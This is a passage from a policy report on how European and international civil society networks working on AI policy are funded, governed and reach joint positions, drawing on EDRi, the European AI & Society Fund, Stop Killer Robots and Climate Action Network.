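EDRi received 14 applications to its first call, for strengthening organisations, and made six grants of €6,000 to €10,000. The grants paid for a staff retreat, outside help with wellbeing and diversity, and, in some cases, running costs that a group could not otherwise meet. Eight members shared more than €100,000 for work on platform accountability, and four received money to oppose spyware and insecure communications.

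The grants differed in purpose because the money came from different sources. Stiftung Mercator and Civitates paid for the platform grants, and the Open Society Justice Initiative paid for the communications work. EDRi financed the six general grants from its own unrestricted income, which allowed it to make them flexible.

The Digital Freedom Fund, based in Amsterdam, regrants on a larger scale, but only for legal action and the research behind it. Its 2025 annual report gives three different totals, which are more than €800,000 for 24 projects, €830,000 for 26 and €725,000 for 24. On any of these figures, the average grant was a little over €30,000. The fund received 132 applications, rated 85 of them positively and funded 18% of the 132, so about 60 projects that it had rated positively got no grant.

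The fund's grants and events reinforce each other. Seven European human rights organisations involved in spyware litigation formed the Pega-Coalition in June 2025. All seven were in the fund's network, and six had received its grants. The fund says its support and introductions contributed greatly, which is plausible because the groups already had a common opponent and similar cases. But 56% of participants at its retreat on AI litigation said they would apply to it for money. People come to such events partly to meet partners and partly to meet the funder, so a good turnout could reflect either motive.

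Each layer of regranting adds its own costs. If two intermediaries in a row each kept 10%, €81,000 of every €100,000 would reach the final group. The European AI & Society Fund does not give grants to other pooled funds or to organisations that mainly regrant, to avoid paying overheads several times.

### Paying one coordinator in one country

The *Climate & AI Coalition*, a project of the Swiss organisation AlgorithmWatch CH, runs from June 2026 to May 2028 and aims to connect people working on climate and on AI in Switzerland and Germany. Peter Freudenstein is the network coordinator, and Clima Now is a partner organisation. The coalition is to produce joint recommendations and press for smaller AI systems that use fewer resources.

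Here the coordinator came before most of the members. AlgorithmWatch CH announced the coalition while still building it, and wants to include business, politicians and academics as well as civil society. Having a coordinator from the start saves the founding groups from running a network in their spare time. But members join a project whose aims and end date somebody else has chosen, and they may not feel responsible for continuing it after May 2028.

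AlgorithmWatch CH has not published a budget for the coalition, but an Italian grant gives an idea of the likely scale. The Good Lobby Italy received €111,708 over two years, or about €56,000 a year, to coordinate a national digital rights network, write a report on Italian AI rules and investigate technology companies' ties to the government.

In France, Civitates gives core support to VoxPublic, which convenes around 150 organisations working on social justice and civil liberties. The organisations meet online every month, and smaller working groups plan for the coming elections. Civitates provides such grants for two years at a time and lets recipients decide how to spend them.

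| Form | Example | Money | Who decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dues | EDRi members | €121,124 in 2025 | The members | Far too small to run an office |
| Pooled fund | European AI & Society Fund | €13.6 million since 2020 | The fund, on behalf of its partners | One refusal closes many doors |
| Regranting by a network | EDRi's pilot | Over €200,000 in 2025 | A committee with three member representatives | Members judge their competitors |
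| Regranting by a specialist fund | Digital Freedom Fund | €725,000 to €830,000 in 2025 | A group of activists and lawyers | Funds fewer than one in five |
| Paid national coordinator | Climate & AI Coalition | Unpublished | The host organisation | Ends with the project |

### Who pays for work on catastrophic risk

Groups worried about catastrophic risk draw on a much larger pool of money, most of it from Coefficient Giving, which advises donors on where to give and was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its main backers are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed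 slightly more than in the whole of 2025.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, is second among funders with published totals. It recommended grants to 89 organisations in 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates from recipients' websites that 86% of the roughly $34 million the fund recommended, or about $29 million, went to AI. Coefficient's figure for the same year was about twelve times larger.

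These totals are uncertain. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) says that many of its figures are best guesses and that the same money can appear twice when one funder gives through another. Some of Coefficient's grants are also not public. The smaller funds offer little alternative. The *Bulletin* says that one was looking for new leadership in April 2026, and that another, which started with $10 million in 2023, seemed to be spending the last of it. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that the organisation is moving towards working with several donors, which would bring in more sources of money but leave much of the grant selection with the same staff.

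Advocacy receives little of this funding. A former employee of the Center for AI Policy, an American lobbying group, reviewed the grants that funders had published by 2025 and found that less than 2% went to organisations that lobby directly. Allowing for unpublished grants, the employee was 90% confident that the true share was between 1% and 15%. The best guess of someone familiar with the funding was 2.5%, which the employee calculated as about $20 million a year out of $800 million. That is several times the €2.4 million in new grants that the European AI & Society Fund awarded in 2025, though the American groups work in a more expensive city and the European fund is only one of several.

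Funders influence which groups meet one another. None of EDRi's 16 foundation donors in 2025 was a main funder of work on catastrophic risk. Rights groups and safety groups therefore go to separate funders' workshops, without anybody deciding to keep them apart. Funders can also deepen the division on purpose, as ECNL invited them to do in its caution about effective altruism groups. An organisation that wanted to hire somebody to work with the other camp would have to persuade a funder to pay for meetings with people outside its field.

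### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

The Center for AI Policy, led by Jason Green-Lowe, ran out of money in 2025. It had wanted the US Congress to license the most powerful AI systems, with independent auditors and emergency powers for the regulator. In two years, its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional offices and drafted model laws on whistleblowers, cybersecurity and planning for advanced AI. Three offices accepted its amendments to their bills.

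The former employee blames both the Center and its funders. The Center hired too quickly, put people in roles that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about strategy, and two of the founding team left early. Several people who knew the funding world told the employee that these failings explained the lack of money more than any aversion to advocacy did. The employee accepted that the failings mattered more than they had first seemed to.

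The employee thinks funders set standards for advocacy that very few organisations can meet. The second criticism is that their staff include about four times as many academic researchers as people with advocacy experience, so they tend to support the kind of work they know. The third is that they prefer projects with quick, visible outputs. That preference works against coordination as well as lobbying, since a lobbying group spends years building relationships that may produce results in a single week.

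Funders seldom explain refusals in public, so their reasons are mostly known second-hand. They reportedly worried that a weak advocate could take up time that lawmakers would have given to a better one, and that clumsy lobbying could turn AI safety into a partisan issue or lead to a bad law that nobody could repeal. The second worry is more serious because a poor campaign, unlike a poor research paper, can damage other people's work as well as waste money. The first is less convincing, because a politician who attends one good event on AI safety is often more willing to attend another.

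Some readers of the employee's account suspected a conflict of interest, since Moskovitz invested early in the AI company Anthropic and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president. The reader who raised the point did not think they were acting in bad faith, but suggested that institutions hire people who already share their outlook, so nobody needs to give an instruction. Another reader pointed out that the Center's money had come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports PauseAI. This second funder kept the Center going for two years, but its support was not enough when no other large funder joined in.

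One closure cannot show whether the bar is too high, because a badly run organisation might have failed even with generous funders. But it does show how concentrated funding can narrow a coalition's demands. The employee knew of no other American advocacy group still drafting laws as ambitious as the Center's. If that was right, decisions by a few grantmakers removed the strongest proposal from the discussion, and the remaining groups did not have to argue against it.

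### What charitable money may legally pay for

The Center was a 501(c)(4), the American legal form for organisations that mainly campaign, which limited who could fund it. Donors can deduct gifts to a 501(c)(3) charity from their taxable income, but lobbying may not be a substantial part of the charity's work, and it may not support or oppose candidates. Donors to a 501(c)(4) cannot deduct their gifts, but the organisation can lobby for its cause without limit. The former employee estimates that the rules and habits of foundations, donor-advised funds and employers' matching schemes keep about 38% of American giving from reaching such groups.

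A charity can choose to replace the vague "substantial part" test with fixed limits on lobbying. It may then spend up to 20% of its first $500,000 of annual spending on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, and smaller shares above that, with a maximum of $1 million. A charity that spends $1 million a year can therefore spend $175,000 on lobbying. A quarter of this, $43,750, may go towards urging the public to contact legislators, the main activity of a group like PauseAI US.

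Private foundations face a stricter rule, which taxes grants they earmark for lobbying. They may still give general support to a charity that lobbies within its own limit. This gives campaigners a legal reason, as well as practical ones, to want unrestricted money. European groups with American donors have to understand these rules too, and in 2025 EDRi's board, managers and finance staff took a refresher course on them.

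Much coordination falls outside the American definition of lobbying, which covers attempts to influence legislation. Groups can exchange news on a call, or comment to a regulator on how to apply an existing law, without lobbying, but drafting a joint letter against a bill counts, including the staff time spent on it.

Germany's Fiscal Code grants tax privileges to organisations that pursue a listed purpose. In 2025 the list included consumer protection, education and climate protection, but not human rights or data protection as such, so digital rights groups have to fit their work under another heading. This is risky. In January 2019 the Federal Fiscal Court ruled against Attac, a network critical of globalisation, holding that "education" did not cover campaigns to push through the organisation's own political demands.

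A German charity may try to influence politics to further its listed purpose, as long as this does not become its main activity. Since January 2022, the finance ministry has also instructed tax offices to tolerate occasional statements on other subjects. A consumer charity that signs one letter about AI at the border should therefore be safe, but one that plans to spend a year co-leading a campaign on the subject should take advice first. No German charity may use its money to support a political party.

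The EU has no charity status, so a group's tax position depends on national law. EU law mainly protects donations that cross borders. In the 2009 Persche case, the Court of Justice held that a member state that gives tax relief for gifts to domestic charities cannot refuse it for an equivalent charity elsewhere in the EU solely because of its location. In 2020 the court ruled that Hungary had broken EU law by making organisations with foreign funding register and label themselves as such. Pooled funds depend on money moving freely across borders, and Civitates reports that politicians in Slovakia, Bulgaria and Hungary tried to pass new laws against foreign funding in 2025.

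EU grants have their own restrictions. In 2024 the European Commission warned its departments about funding agreements that commit recipients to lobbying particular EU institutions or their members, for example through letters and meetings. Recipients may still lobby them with other money. Campaigners seeking EU funding for a network therefore usually describe its training, research and public information, and have to find a foundation to fund the rest.

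A coalition with members in all three systems needs a budget that separates lobbying from other work. Charitable grants can safely pay for a tracker, a legal briefing or a training day. When the coalition starts lobbying on a bill, each member should know which of its own funds is paying for its staff.

### Conditions on a grant

Funders also set their own conditions. In its current call, described in *Building Narrative Power*, the European AI & Society Fund offers up to €150,000 for organisations to test new ways of talking about data centres, jobs and young people. Up to three organisations may apply together. They choose a lead applicant, which must sign a memorandum of understanding with the others if they win.

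The fund expects about 25 applicants to reach the second stage. They must supply two years of accounts, an audit report if they have one, and answers to a questionnaire on how they are run. The fund usually pays half the grant on signing, 40% midway once the partners have spent the first instalment, and 10% at the end, so partners with a full grant must cover the last €15,000 themselves until the project ends. Grantees must take part in a learning programme and should not count on a renewal. The call opened on 16 July 2026, decisions are due on 14 December, and work starts in February 2027.

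Each requirement is defensible, since the fund has to account to its own donors and to the foundation network that hosts it. Together they suit planned projects better than coalitions that form within a week in response to a leaked draft. The three-partner limit also excludes groups as large as EDRi's AI core group, which has 20 active members. The Collective Action Fund suits that kind of work better, but it is much smaller.

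Renewal decisions give a funder its strongest influence over grantees. The fund assessed proposals from 24 Build grantees for the latest round, renewed 14 and ended its support for the other 10. It says it will try to keep former grantees involved in its wider activities. Even so, a group has reason to sound cooperative if it could lose its grant the following year.

### Should funders make their grantees coordinate?

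One argument for requiring groups to coordinate is that, left to themselves, they will free-ride on each other's efforts and coordinate too little. A funder that supports 20 groups benefits from their combined results and can see who is duplicating whose work. It can make attendance at a monthly call a condition of the grant, so that groups no longer gain by staying away. CeSIA complained that every safety organisation promotes its own idea, and funders also have the authority to end that.

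A funder can only enforce coordination that it can check. It can count meetings, signatures and memoranda of understanding, but it cannot easily tell whether a group passed on the most useful thing it heard that week, and groups that compete for the same grants have a reason to withhold it. The similar organisations that paired up for the European AI & Society Fund's 2025 call may have looked for the easiest partner that met the criteria.

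The danger to dissent is more serious. If a funder rewards agreement, a group that thinks the common demand is too weak must either support it anyway or risk losing funding. Pooled funding makes this worse, because foundations that might have disagreed with one another make a single decision. The European AI & Society Fund urges funders to coordinate, and in its *Strategy 2026-2030* it promises to help funders and civil society counter the powerful interests that dominate AI. It also aims to attract a more diverse set of funders, but if they all join the same pool, a group the pool rejects is no better off.

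Letting campaigners decide on grants removes some of the funder's power. The Digital Freedom Fund began handing decisions to a Community Peer Group of activists and lawyers in 2025, first for research and then for all applications. EDRi's committee has three representatives of its members, a staff member and an outside expert. These people know the field, but it is small enough that their roles can overlap. Paige Collings of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, sat on the first peer group and is also on EDRi's board. She was encouraged by how much the peer group agreed, though that agreement might worry a group with an unpopular position.

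Almost all the public evidence comes from funders and the groups they support, and grantees are unlikely to publish complaints about a donor. What a funder can reasonably ask probably depends on whether a service only informs members or commits them to a position. A funder can reasonably require its grantees to tell one another what they are working on, because this takes little effort and doesn't change their policy demands. It can also offer extra money for joint positions, as the Collective Action Fund does, but a group should be able to decline without risking its core grant.

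## How do long-running international networks make decisions and hold together?

A funded network still needs a way to agree on its positions and keep the members who lose the argument. Two international networks have long had to do this. Stop Killer Robots has campaigned since 2013 for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human input. Climate Action Network has linked environmental groups since the 1980s. Most public information about how they work comes from their own charters and annual reports, which are reliable on rules and money but seldom cover internal disputes.

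### Three ways to run a network

*Modes of Network Governance* (Provan and Kenis, 2008) sorts networks of independent organisations by who runs them. In the simplest kind, the members make every decision together and share the work. In the second, one member leads, usually because it has money and standing that the others lack. In the third, the members, or sometimes a funder, set up a separate body solely to run the network. This body can be a single coordinator or an office with a director, staff and a board, like EDRi's in Brussels.

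Provan and Kenis argued that the best way to govern a network depends on how widely members trust one another, how many there are, how far they agree on goals, and how much the work needs skills that individual members lack.

| | Members share the work | One member leads | A separate body administers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Most members trust one another | Members trust the leader, though not always one another | Fairly widespread |
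| Number of members | Few, probably under six to eight | Moderate | Moderate to many |
| Agreement on goals | High | Moderately low | Moderately high |
| Need for shared skills, such as fundraising | Low | Moderate | High |
| Main strength | Flexible, with committed members | Efficient, and outsiders already know the leader | Stable, with some say for members |
| Main weakness | Slow; a few members do most of the work and burn out | The leader's needs come first and others lose interest | Members may find it bureaucratic, and it is hard to change |

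They also expected that as a network grows, its members would tend to hand the work over to a leader or a separate body and rarely take it back.

The table contains predictions, which Provan and Kenis based on earlier research and their own observations, much of it on health services and business. *Modes of Network Governance Revisited*, a later review of the studies that cite them, found that researchers had widely adopted their vocabulary but that the theory needed more testing. The table is best read as informed rules of thumb.

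The rules of thumb raise a problem for any network that spans rights groups and catastrophic-risk groups. Future Matters wanted a separate office to run such a network, but that form suits members who mostly agree on goals, and these two camps do not. In theory, members who agree less are better served by a leading member that can make decisions the others would not reach by themselves, but no organisation has that authority in both camps. If Provan and Kenis are right, such a network would do better to begin with services that only inform its members.

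### How Stop Killer Robots is run

Stop Killer Robots has taken two of the three forms in turn. A group of organisations founded it in October 2012 and launched it publicly in 2013. Human Rights Watch coordinated it until 2021, according to the campaign's *Steering Committee* page, and brought experience from earlier campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions. Another founder, Mines Action Canada, hosted the campaign's money and staff for several years. The campaign then became a Swiss association, which was registered in 2023 and started operating in August 2025 with its own secretariat in Geneva.

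Provan and Kenis expected a growing network to follow this path. The coalition had 113 member organisations in 57 countries when Human Rights Watch addressed diplomats in 2019. By the end of 2025 it had 301 in 76 countries, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025*.

Membership is open to non-governmental organisations, from the campaign group Avaaz, which claims nearly 69 million members, to small peace groups. Students, volunteers and young professionals who don't belong to a member organisation can join a Youth Network, which had 210 people in 53 countries at the end of 2025.

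Nine of the 301 members of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots sit on its steering committee, which controls admissions, small grants and staffing, and guides policy and strategy. They include Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International, Mines Action Canada, the Dutch peace organisation PAX and SEHLAC, a network for Latin America and the Caribbean. In 2018, when the coalition was much smaller, the committee had eleven members, according to the Campaign's *Steering Committee members* (2018).

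So far this has suited a campaign with a single demand, because members who join have already accepted the main decision. It may suit the campaign less well now that its scope has widened. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2023* (2024) describes its mission as a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control. In 2025 the campaign also took on AI-enabled targeting, software that advises commanders, and the automation of harm by armed forces and groups more broadly. The executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, describes a "pipeline of harm" that begins when somebody collects personal data without consent.

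The wider mandate brings the campaign closer to digital rights groups, and the treaty is still its main aim. But a group that joined to stop machines from choosing targets may have no position on software that only recommends them. If it objects, it has to persuade a committee it probably doesn't sit on.

### The campaign's money

The new association's first accounts cover only August to December 2025. It received about 1.2 million Swiss francs and spent about 481,000, including 106,000 on staff and 68,000 on national programmes. It ended the year with a surplus of about 735,000 francs, enough for seven or eight months at the same rate of spending. These figures are not a reliable basis for estimating a full year, because a new organisation often receives money well before it spends it.

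Stop Killer Robots gets most of its money through one foundation in Geneva, the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation. In its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the campaign made finding more donors its priority for 2025. It added online donations, but the foundation still supplied most of its funds that year. If the foundation changed its priorities, the steering committee would have a few months to find another funder.

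The campaign gave its members $232,280 in small grants between June 2024 and March 2025. It reports that these supported national work in 26 countries, though its list names only 25. Across 26 countries, the grants average less than $9,000 each, and the total also paid for regional and thematic projects.

### What the campaign won in Geneva

The campaign has directed much of its lobbying at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts weapons considered excessively cruel or indiscriminate. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. When their five-yearly review conference failed to agree on negotiations in 2021, the campaign, then called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and a few others of using the consensus rule to hold the majority hostage.

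The next conference met in November 2026. A few days earlier, Stop Killer Robots, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch jointly set out their aims in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

| | What the three organisations asked for | What states agreed on 21 November |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Negotiate | "Elaborate" |
| Product | A legally binding protocol | An "instrument"; government experts may recommend whether it should be binding |
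| Time allowed | One year | Two years |
| Content | Ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others | Not fixed |

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority began the week backing a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but the United States and Russia then weakened the wording in closed meetings. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still included the word "negotiate" and a mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 a.m. both had gone. Løvold's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for binding rules, but *Armi autonome letali* (2026), from the Italian news site Notizie.it, gives a similar account. It adds that, according to two EU diplomats, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria, which wanted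 a treaty, softened their positions for fear of leaving with nothing.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate" in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

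The campaign deserves some credit for the level of government support. In 2024 it lobbied states to send their views to the UN Secretary-General. Of the 58 that did, 47 favoured some form of prohibition or regulation. It also supported the first meeting of African governments on autonomous weapons, in Freetown, where West African states called for a binding agreement. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to move towards negotiations based on the existing draft, and four more joined them in November. By September 2026 support for negotiations had reached a record, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

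Austria, Brazil, the Red Cross and the Secretary-General, among others, pushed in the same direction, so nobody can isolate the campaign's effect. Support in the UN General Assembly has stopped growing. Resolutions on autonomous weapons won 166 votes in 2024 and 164 in 2025, and 163 states backed the latest in a committee vote in autumn 2026. The campaign had about as many governments on its side as it was likely to get. The remaining obstacle was a procedure that lets one government block the other 127. The campaign seems to have helped keep the subject on the agenda for 13 years but to have had little influence on the final wording.

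This leaves campaigners disagreeing about where to go next. Løvold thinks governments that want a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. Governments have done this before, negotiating the 1997 landmine treaty and the 2008 cluster munitions convention outside this forum and without the states that refused to join. A treaty made this way would not bind Russia or the United States, though it might make the weapons harder to defend in public. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had already pointed states to a procedural alternative in case consensus failed.

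The subject also brings together groups that rarely cooperate. In Geneva the Future of Life Institute, best known for its warnings about superintelligence, criticised the result in much the same terms as Human Rights Watch did.

### How Climate Action Network reaches a position

Climate Action Network covers a much wider subject and has far more members, counting more than 1,900 organisations in over 130 countries. Future Matters used nearly the same numbers in its network proposal around 2024, so they are probably rounded and seldom updated.

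Most members of Climate Action Network join through a national or regional branch, called a "node". Under the *CAN Charter* (2021), each branch should try to have its own legal status, raise its own money and elect its own leadership. CAN EECCA (2023), which covers Eastern Europe, the Caucasus and Central Asia, has a separate charter and a board of up to five people elected by its members for two years. Members of Climate Action Network Canada (2025) adopted their own new charter after two years of consultation.

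The centre has few powers over the branches. The international general assembly approves new branches and can withdraw the right to use the network's name and logo. The international board may step in when a branch breaks the charter or the code of conduct. The secretariat mainly coordinates the branches' international work.

International positions begin in working groups, which interested members can join. The network then seeks consensus among all its members and branches. It counts a position as agreed even if "a small minority" objects. The charter sets no number for this, and the working group's coordinators and the secretariat judge whether the minority is small.

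An objector has two possible remedies:

- A single member that took part in drafting can have its disagreement recorded in a footnote.
- A branch that formally disagrees can stop the network from adopting the statement at all.

If 60 organisations help write a text on carbon markets and three dislike it, the network publishes the text with a footnote. If one branch objects, the network publishes nothing. A new branch needs only three members, so in principle three organisations could block a statement that the other 1,900 support. The general assembly's control over new branches makes deliberate abuse unlikely.

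Climate Action Network's veto does less damage than the similar rule that defeated the treaty campaigners in Geneva. Governments need a shared text to create a treaty, but when the network fails to agree, its members and branches can still publish their own statements without contradicting a network position.

Once the network has adopted a position, members' statements should not contradict it. The code of conduct treats "publicly and actively undermining" a position as a serious breach, which can lead to expulsion in the worst cases. The 2021 statement on the EU AI Act left its signatories much freer to dissent, but a body that speaks to governments with one voice every year probably needs the stricter rule.

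Disputes go to the international board, which must try mediation first. If mediation fails, both sides can agree to arbitration, which is final. If either side refuses, the general assembly decides.

### Splits and complaints

Footnotes could not resolve the network's best-known division, because they can record an objection to one paragraph but are not much use to a member that objects to the whole approach. At the UN climate talks in Bali in 2007, groups including Friends of the Earth International and Focus on the Global South formed Climate Justice Now!, a rival network. They opposed carbon trading and wanted a more confrontational movement with stronger leadership from poorer countries.

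Networks also run into trouble over how people treat each other. Climate Action Network's *Governance* page describes a complaints system for bullying and harassment at its events and among its staff. An outside company receives the complaints and passes them to a personnel consultancy, so people can report the network's leaders. The service works only in English, which is a serious gap for a network with members in 130 countries.

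Stop Killer Robots has had no public split on that scale. Its critics focus on the forum where it seeks a treaty. The weaker points of its organisation are its finances and its small steering committee.

### Rules an AI network would have to write

Both networks limit membership to organisations that share a purpose. Climate Action Network requires members to promote ambitious climate action. Its charter also commits it to "a nuclear free future", so a climate group that favours nuclear power would have to accept that goal to join. An AI network could write a similar test, but each additional commitment would exclude some groups. Most rights groups would stay out if it required support for a pause in AI development, while AI companies could join if it required only support for "responsible AI".

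Climate Action Network excludes organisations that represent government or industry interests, but its charter has no rule on who may donate to a member. If an AI policy network banned company money, it would exclude EDRi, which accepts some. A workable compromise would be to require members to disclose every company donation, and to refuse groups that depend on an AI developer for a large share of their income.

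Some networks admit companies. Partnership on AI has 140 member organisations from industry, academia and civil society, so it is useful for discussing good practice but poorly suited to campaigning against its own members. Access Now left in 2020, saying it had not seen the partnership change member companies' attitudes.

Voting rules matter most when one kind of member far outnumbers another. For example, a network might have 30 rights groups and 10 catastrophic-risk groups.

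| Rule | Votes needed | What it means for the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 21 | The 30 can pass anything without them |
| Three-quarters | 30 | The same |
| 80% | 32 | At least two of them must agree |
| Every member has a veto | 40 | Any one of them can block, and so can any of the 30 |
| 80%, and each camp can block by majority | 32 | Six of them can block |

The last rule adapts the branch veto to the two camps. It would protect the smaller camp and lead to fewer joint positions, but officials would take those positions more seriously. Groups that fit both camps, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, would have to pick one.

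Whether a convener should take its own positions depends on what the network does. Future Matters offered to be neutral, which would help in a network that mostly shares information. Stop Killer Robots' staff openly campaign for a treaty, and members accept this because they all joined for that reason. A neutral convener that later starts to lobby will lose the members who relied on its neutrality, so a network needs to decide whether its convener will be neutral before it hires anyone.

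Members also need to know who speaks for them. Before the Geneva conference, a shared press release separately quoted officials from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, so no organisation had to speak for the others. Climate Action Network's board members represent the whole network rather than their own region or employer. On a fast-moving subject like AI, a network could let its staff repeat agreed positions freely but require them to check quickly with members before saying anything new.

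Both networks promise openness, which can conflict with confidentiality. Climate Action Network's charter stresses transparency throughout and lists misrepresenting the network, but not leaking, as a serious breach. A group that shares a draft law from a friendly official needs a firmer promise of confidentiality. The network could remove anyone who breaks a confidence, while keeping its decisions and accounts open to every member.

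Each branch of Climate Action Network must publish its own procedures for resignation, suspension and expulsion. An AI network would need to decide what happens to a departing member's signature on earlier statements, its access to confidential material, and any unspent grant money. Catastrophic-risk groups and rights groups have had public disputes, and they would find it easier to join if they could leave without another one.

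### What groups elsewhere gain, and who sets the agenda

For its 2026 report *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance*, CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society organisations based in Johannesburg, asked organisations about their work on AI. Only 17% said they try to influence how governments and companies develop, use or regulate AI. About a third would like to, and nearly half do no such work.

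Respondents mentioned a lack of money and expertise, secrecy about where AI is in use, and hostile governments. International meetings add travel costs, strict visa rules and the dominance of English. Joining remotely doesn't always help, because a group in South Sudan may lack a reliable connection and data can be expensive.

An international network can remove some of these obstacles. Stop Killer Robots paid for 19 campaigners from 16 countries, nine of them in Africa, Asia or Latin America, to attend UN talks in New York in May 2025. In Paraguay, the digital rights group TEDIC, a member of the coalition, held an exhibition on AI and automated violence in its office. More than 200 people came, and TEDIC persuaded another parliamentarian to sign the campaign's pledge.

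Paying for a group to attend a meeting does not give it any control over what the meeting discusses. A Nigerian organisation told CIVICUS that private companies often dominate the discussions that groups like it are invited to. Disha Verma of the Tech Global Institute, who works on India, described the same problem with grants, saying that funders readily support people who want to build an AI safety institute or propose red lines and guardrails, but not people who argue that the police or welfare offices should not use AI at all. Many of the best-funded international projects are of the first kind, so a network that chooses its work to attract funding will probably take up their agenda.

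The same demand can also mean something different in another country. European rights groups want strong regulators with access to companies' systems. Verma warned that India's government, which she called authoritarian, could use new powers over AI for surveillance and censorship, though she thought leaving companies alone was dangerous too. An Indian group might reasonably refuse to sign a global statement that European groups consider uncontroversial. A footnote or a regional veto would at least make the objection visible before the statement was published.

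Signing can be dangerous. Respondents feared that governments would retaliate or cancel their registration, and one in Afghanistan said security concerns kept it out of AI advocacy. A network that measures members' commitment by their public signatures would treat these groups as free-riders. They could contribute evidence privately if the network had a secure way to receive it.

Brazilian digital rights organisations have made considerable progress through their own coalition, Coalizão Direitos na Rede. Civil society groups opposed an early AI bill that relied largely on companies to regulate themselves. A researcher told CIVICUS that the bill "was really favored by the industry". Lawmakers turned to a more comprehensive proposal, Bill 2338/2023, which regulates AI by level of risk, as the EU does. CIVICUS counts this as a success for Brazilian advocacy, although its evidence comes mainly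 from people who share the advocates' position. Congress had still not enacted the bill when CIVICUS finished its research in 2026, and companies had stepped up their lobbying. In December 2025 the coalition was still demanding more openness and a larger role for civil society in the debate.

Brazilian campaigners had a national bill, a domestic coalition and lawmakers who spoke their language, so they did not need an international network to tell them what to ask for. They might still learn from European groups how exemptions for police and border agencies entered the EU AI Act late in the negotiations, and European groups could learn from them how to replace an industry-friendly draft with a stronger one. The EU's decision to delay its rules may also have given Brazilian companies an argument, so Brazilian campaigners have a reason to want a say in how European groups respond.

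Power is spread more evenly across regions on Climate Action Network's board than on Stop Killer Robots' steering committee. Seven of the climate network's 15 board members come from branches in Africa, Asia, the Arab world, Latin America and the Pacific. At least five of the nine organisations that steer Stop Killer Robots have their headquarters in Europe or North America. But governments in the global South have often taken the initiative on autonomous weapons, and Brazil spoke for the 42 states in September 2025.

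A branch that cannot afford staff benefits less from seats on a board. Climate Action Network's charter earmarks some of the money raised centrally for branches that need it, especially in developing countries. Funders' conditions and the secretariat's basic services take priority, so support for poorer branches is likely to be among the first things to shrink when income falls.
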